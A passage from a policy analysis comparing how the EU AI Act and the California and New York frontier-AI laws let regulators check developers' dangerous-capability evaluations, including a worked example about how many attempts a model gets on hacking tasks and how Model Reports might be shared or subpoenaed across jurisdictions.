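The letter's calls for evaluations and for the capacity to verify developers' claims depend on each other. The Commission cannot move from requests to evaluations without people who can run them, or at least choose and supervise the experts who do. The international Technology Stability Board that Canada proposed and the letter calls for could help if it shared testers or results between governments. But it would take years to set up, and the Commission already has OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers.

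The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) also contrasts European self-declaration with independent assessment under the draft Great American AI Act, and concludes that the American proposal is more onerous. The comparison covers the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not the duties for general-purpose models. Still, it shows that European rules are not always stricter about who checks the developer's work.

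### How the EU can manage with fewer testers

The Commission can, among other options, appoint outside experts for an Article 92 evaluation, so it does not need a permanent team for each kind of risk. In the invented case, three specialists could repeat the 100 hacking tasks and report the new score. The AI Office would need someone to decide what to test and assess the results, but it would not need its own hacking laboratory.

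Hiring has limits, partly because the Commission would compete for the same few experts with the companies it wants to test. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, notes doubts about whether AI oversight is possible or affordable at all. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning about the pitfalls.

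Requiring developers to justify their methods may save a regulator more work than hiring technical staff. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must do so in writing, and the European Commission expects other developers to demonstrate compliance too. An official can ask why a developer gave its model one attempt at a task when a hacker could make three. If the report gives no reason, the official can see that it is missing without running any tests.

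The published score also works against the developer. Anyone can calculate from it, with simple arithmetic, that three attempts could give as much as 66%, so the developer has to explain why a threshold of 50% is safe. The easiest way would be to run the extra attempts at its own expense. It is unclear whether an Article 91 request can cover results from a test the company has never run, but a developer that declined to run one would have a weak defense against a charge of negligence.

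This shift has a formal limit, because the Commission must still prove an intentional or negligent infringement before it can impose a fine. Requiring reasons also helps the regulator much more with poor explanations than with good ones, which still take specialists to assess. A large developer could reply with 40 pages arguing that its tasks simulate networks that lock out intruders after one failure, and the official would then need an expert to find any flaw.

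Refusals are simpler to penalise. If a developer withholds its logs or denies access to the model, the Commission can fine it without knowing what the logs contain or what the model can do. It can do this even when it has too few staff to evaluate the model quickly. If the Commission never used its access powers, though, the threat would lose its effect in time, so it needs to test at least a few models.

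External evaluators help in a similar way, because they give officials a second result to compare with the developer's. If the developer reported a score of 30% and its outside evaluator reported 60%, an official without technical training could see that the difference needed explaining, though deciding which score to believe would still take expertise.

### What the same staff could achieve

If each regulator had lawyers but nobody who understood evaluations, the Commission could still punish missing reports, refused requests and replies that contradicted other documents. The EU Act's duty to evaluate at the state of the art would go largely unenforced. California could sue over missing frameworks and broken numerical promises. The two regulators would accomplish similar things, though California would have help from the public and the Commission could impose larger fines.

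If California and the Commission each then hired five good evaluators, each hire would accomplish more under the EU's law. California's evaluators could read every summary and tell the Attorney General where to send subpoenas, but they could do nothing about a developer that had made only one attempt if its framework allowed one. The Commission's evaluators could demand the logs, get access to the model, run three attempts and recommend an order.

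The state laws therefore depend less on the regulator's technical capacity, but they also benefit less from it. For a government that has no evaluators and little prospect of hiring any, SB 53 is the more realistic law to copy. A government that can recruit even a small team loses a good deal by copying it, because the team would often find problems that the law did not allow it to fix.

Even when a duty isn't enforced, developers spend money on complying with it, honest companies may spend more than careless ones, and people may assume that officials have checked a model when nobody has. The EU can make that mistaken assumption less likely by stating which models it has tested. It has not yet announced any Article 92 evaluation, so a model being on sale in Europe is little evidence that officials have tested it.

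### What reports to Brussels could do for the states

Most large developers operate in both the EU and the US, so the states might benefit from the EU's stricter duty without hiring anyone. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many did with the EU's data protection law. The Center is discussing the three state laws, but its reasoning could also apply to the EU AI Act.

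This argument is more convincing for tests than for disclosure. A developer that makes ten attempts per task to satisfy EU regulators has no reason to run a worse test for California, since it can use the same result in both places. But it can easily send a full report to one government and publish a short summary for the other. Anthropic has already shown that a company can keep separate safety documents for legal and voluntary purposes.

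The evidence from published reports is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies that publicly described their elicitation in 2025, had all signed the Code's safety chapter, but so had xAI, which described none. The three had also been publishing test results before the Code existed, so the Code may have had little to do with their decision to describe elicitation.

CSIS doubts that the EU exported its rules to the states and argues that the regimes developed together, with many of the same people involved. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and the first-named author of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which coined California's "trust but verify" approach. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair for the Code's safety chapter and later contributed to the Carnegie report. This helps explain why the documents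 overlap, which makes it easier to reuse material written for one regulator with another. For example, a section on cyber risk written for the AI Office would also cover several of the points in California's law.

Model Reports could be most useful to the states as evidence. The Commission must keep developers' submissions confidential, so it probably could not forward a report to California. But the developer keeps a copy, and a state could try to subpoena it. If the Model Report listed 66% for three attempts while the public report listed only the 30%, a lawyer could see the contradiction. The Attorney General would get a detailed technical account that EU rules required the company to write, and would need far less help to understand the company's tests.

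New York may not even need a subpoena, because DIGIT could try to use its rulemaking power to require large developers to send it any Model Report they had given the AI Office. A developer could object that this went beyond the act or put trade secrets at risk, but not that the report would be expensive to prepare, since it would already exist. DIGIT would still want someone with the technical knowledge to understand the report.

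SB 53 offers another route, because a developer that adopted part of the EU's Code in its framework would make that part enforceable in California. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates international standards, and requires the developer to follow that framework. But as the worked case shows, if the developer adopted the words "state of the art", California would have to decide what they require, which is the hardest question under the EU's rules. The state would do better if developers copied specific items, such as the number of attempts or the qualifications of testers.

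In the EU, signatories must provide a Model Report for models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but neither California nor New York classes these as frontier models. EU regulators could therefore receive detailed evidence about most of the Claude models of 2026, while California would have no framework duty to compare it with.

Information can also pass from the American states to the EU. Officials in Brussels can read Californian transparency reports and use outsiders' criticisms of them to decide which Model Reports deserve attention. Documents made public in California's case against OpenAI could also help the Commission. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, lets DIGIT pass incident reports and summaries of in-house risk to "other governmental entities", which it does not expressly limit to American ones. SB 53 names the governor, the legislature,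 the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports, so California probably could not share them with the AI Office in the same way.

A developer that expects New York to ask for its Model Report may write the report more cautiously, or ask its lawyers to remove candid remarks about weak tests. If the AI Office notices the missing candour, it can resist this better than the states can, because the Code specifies what the report must contain and the Commission can fine a developer for a misleading answer to a follow-up question.
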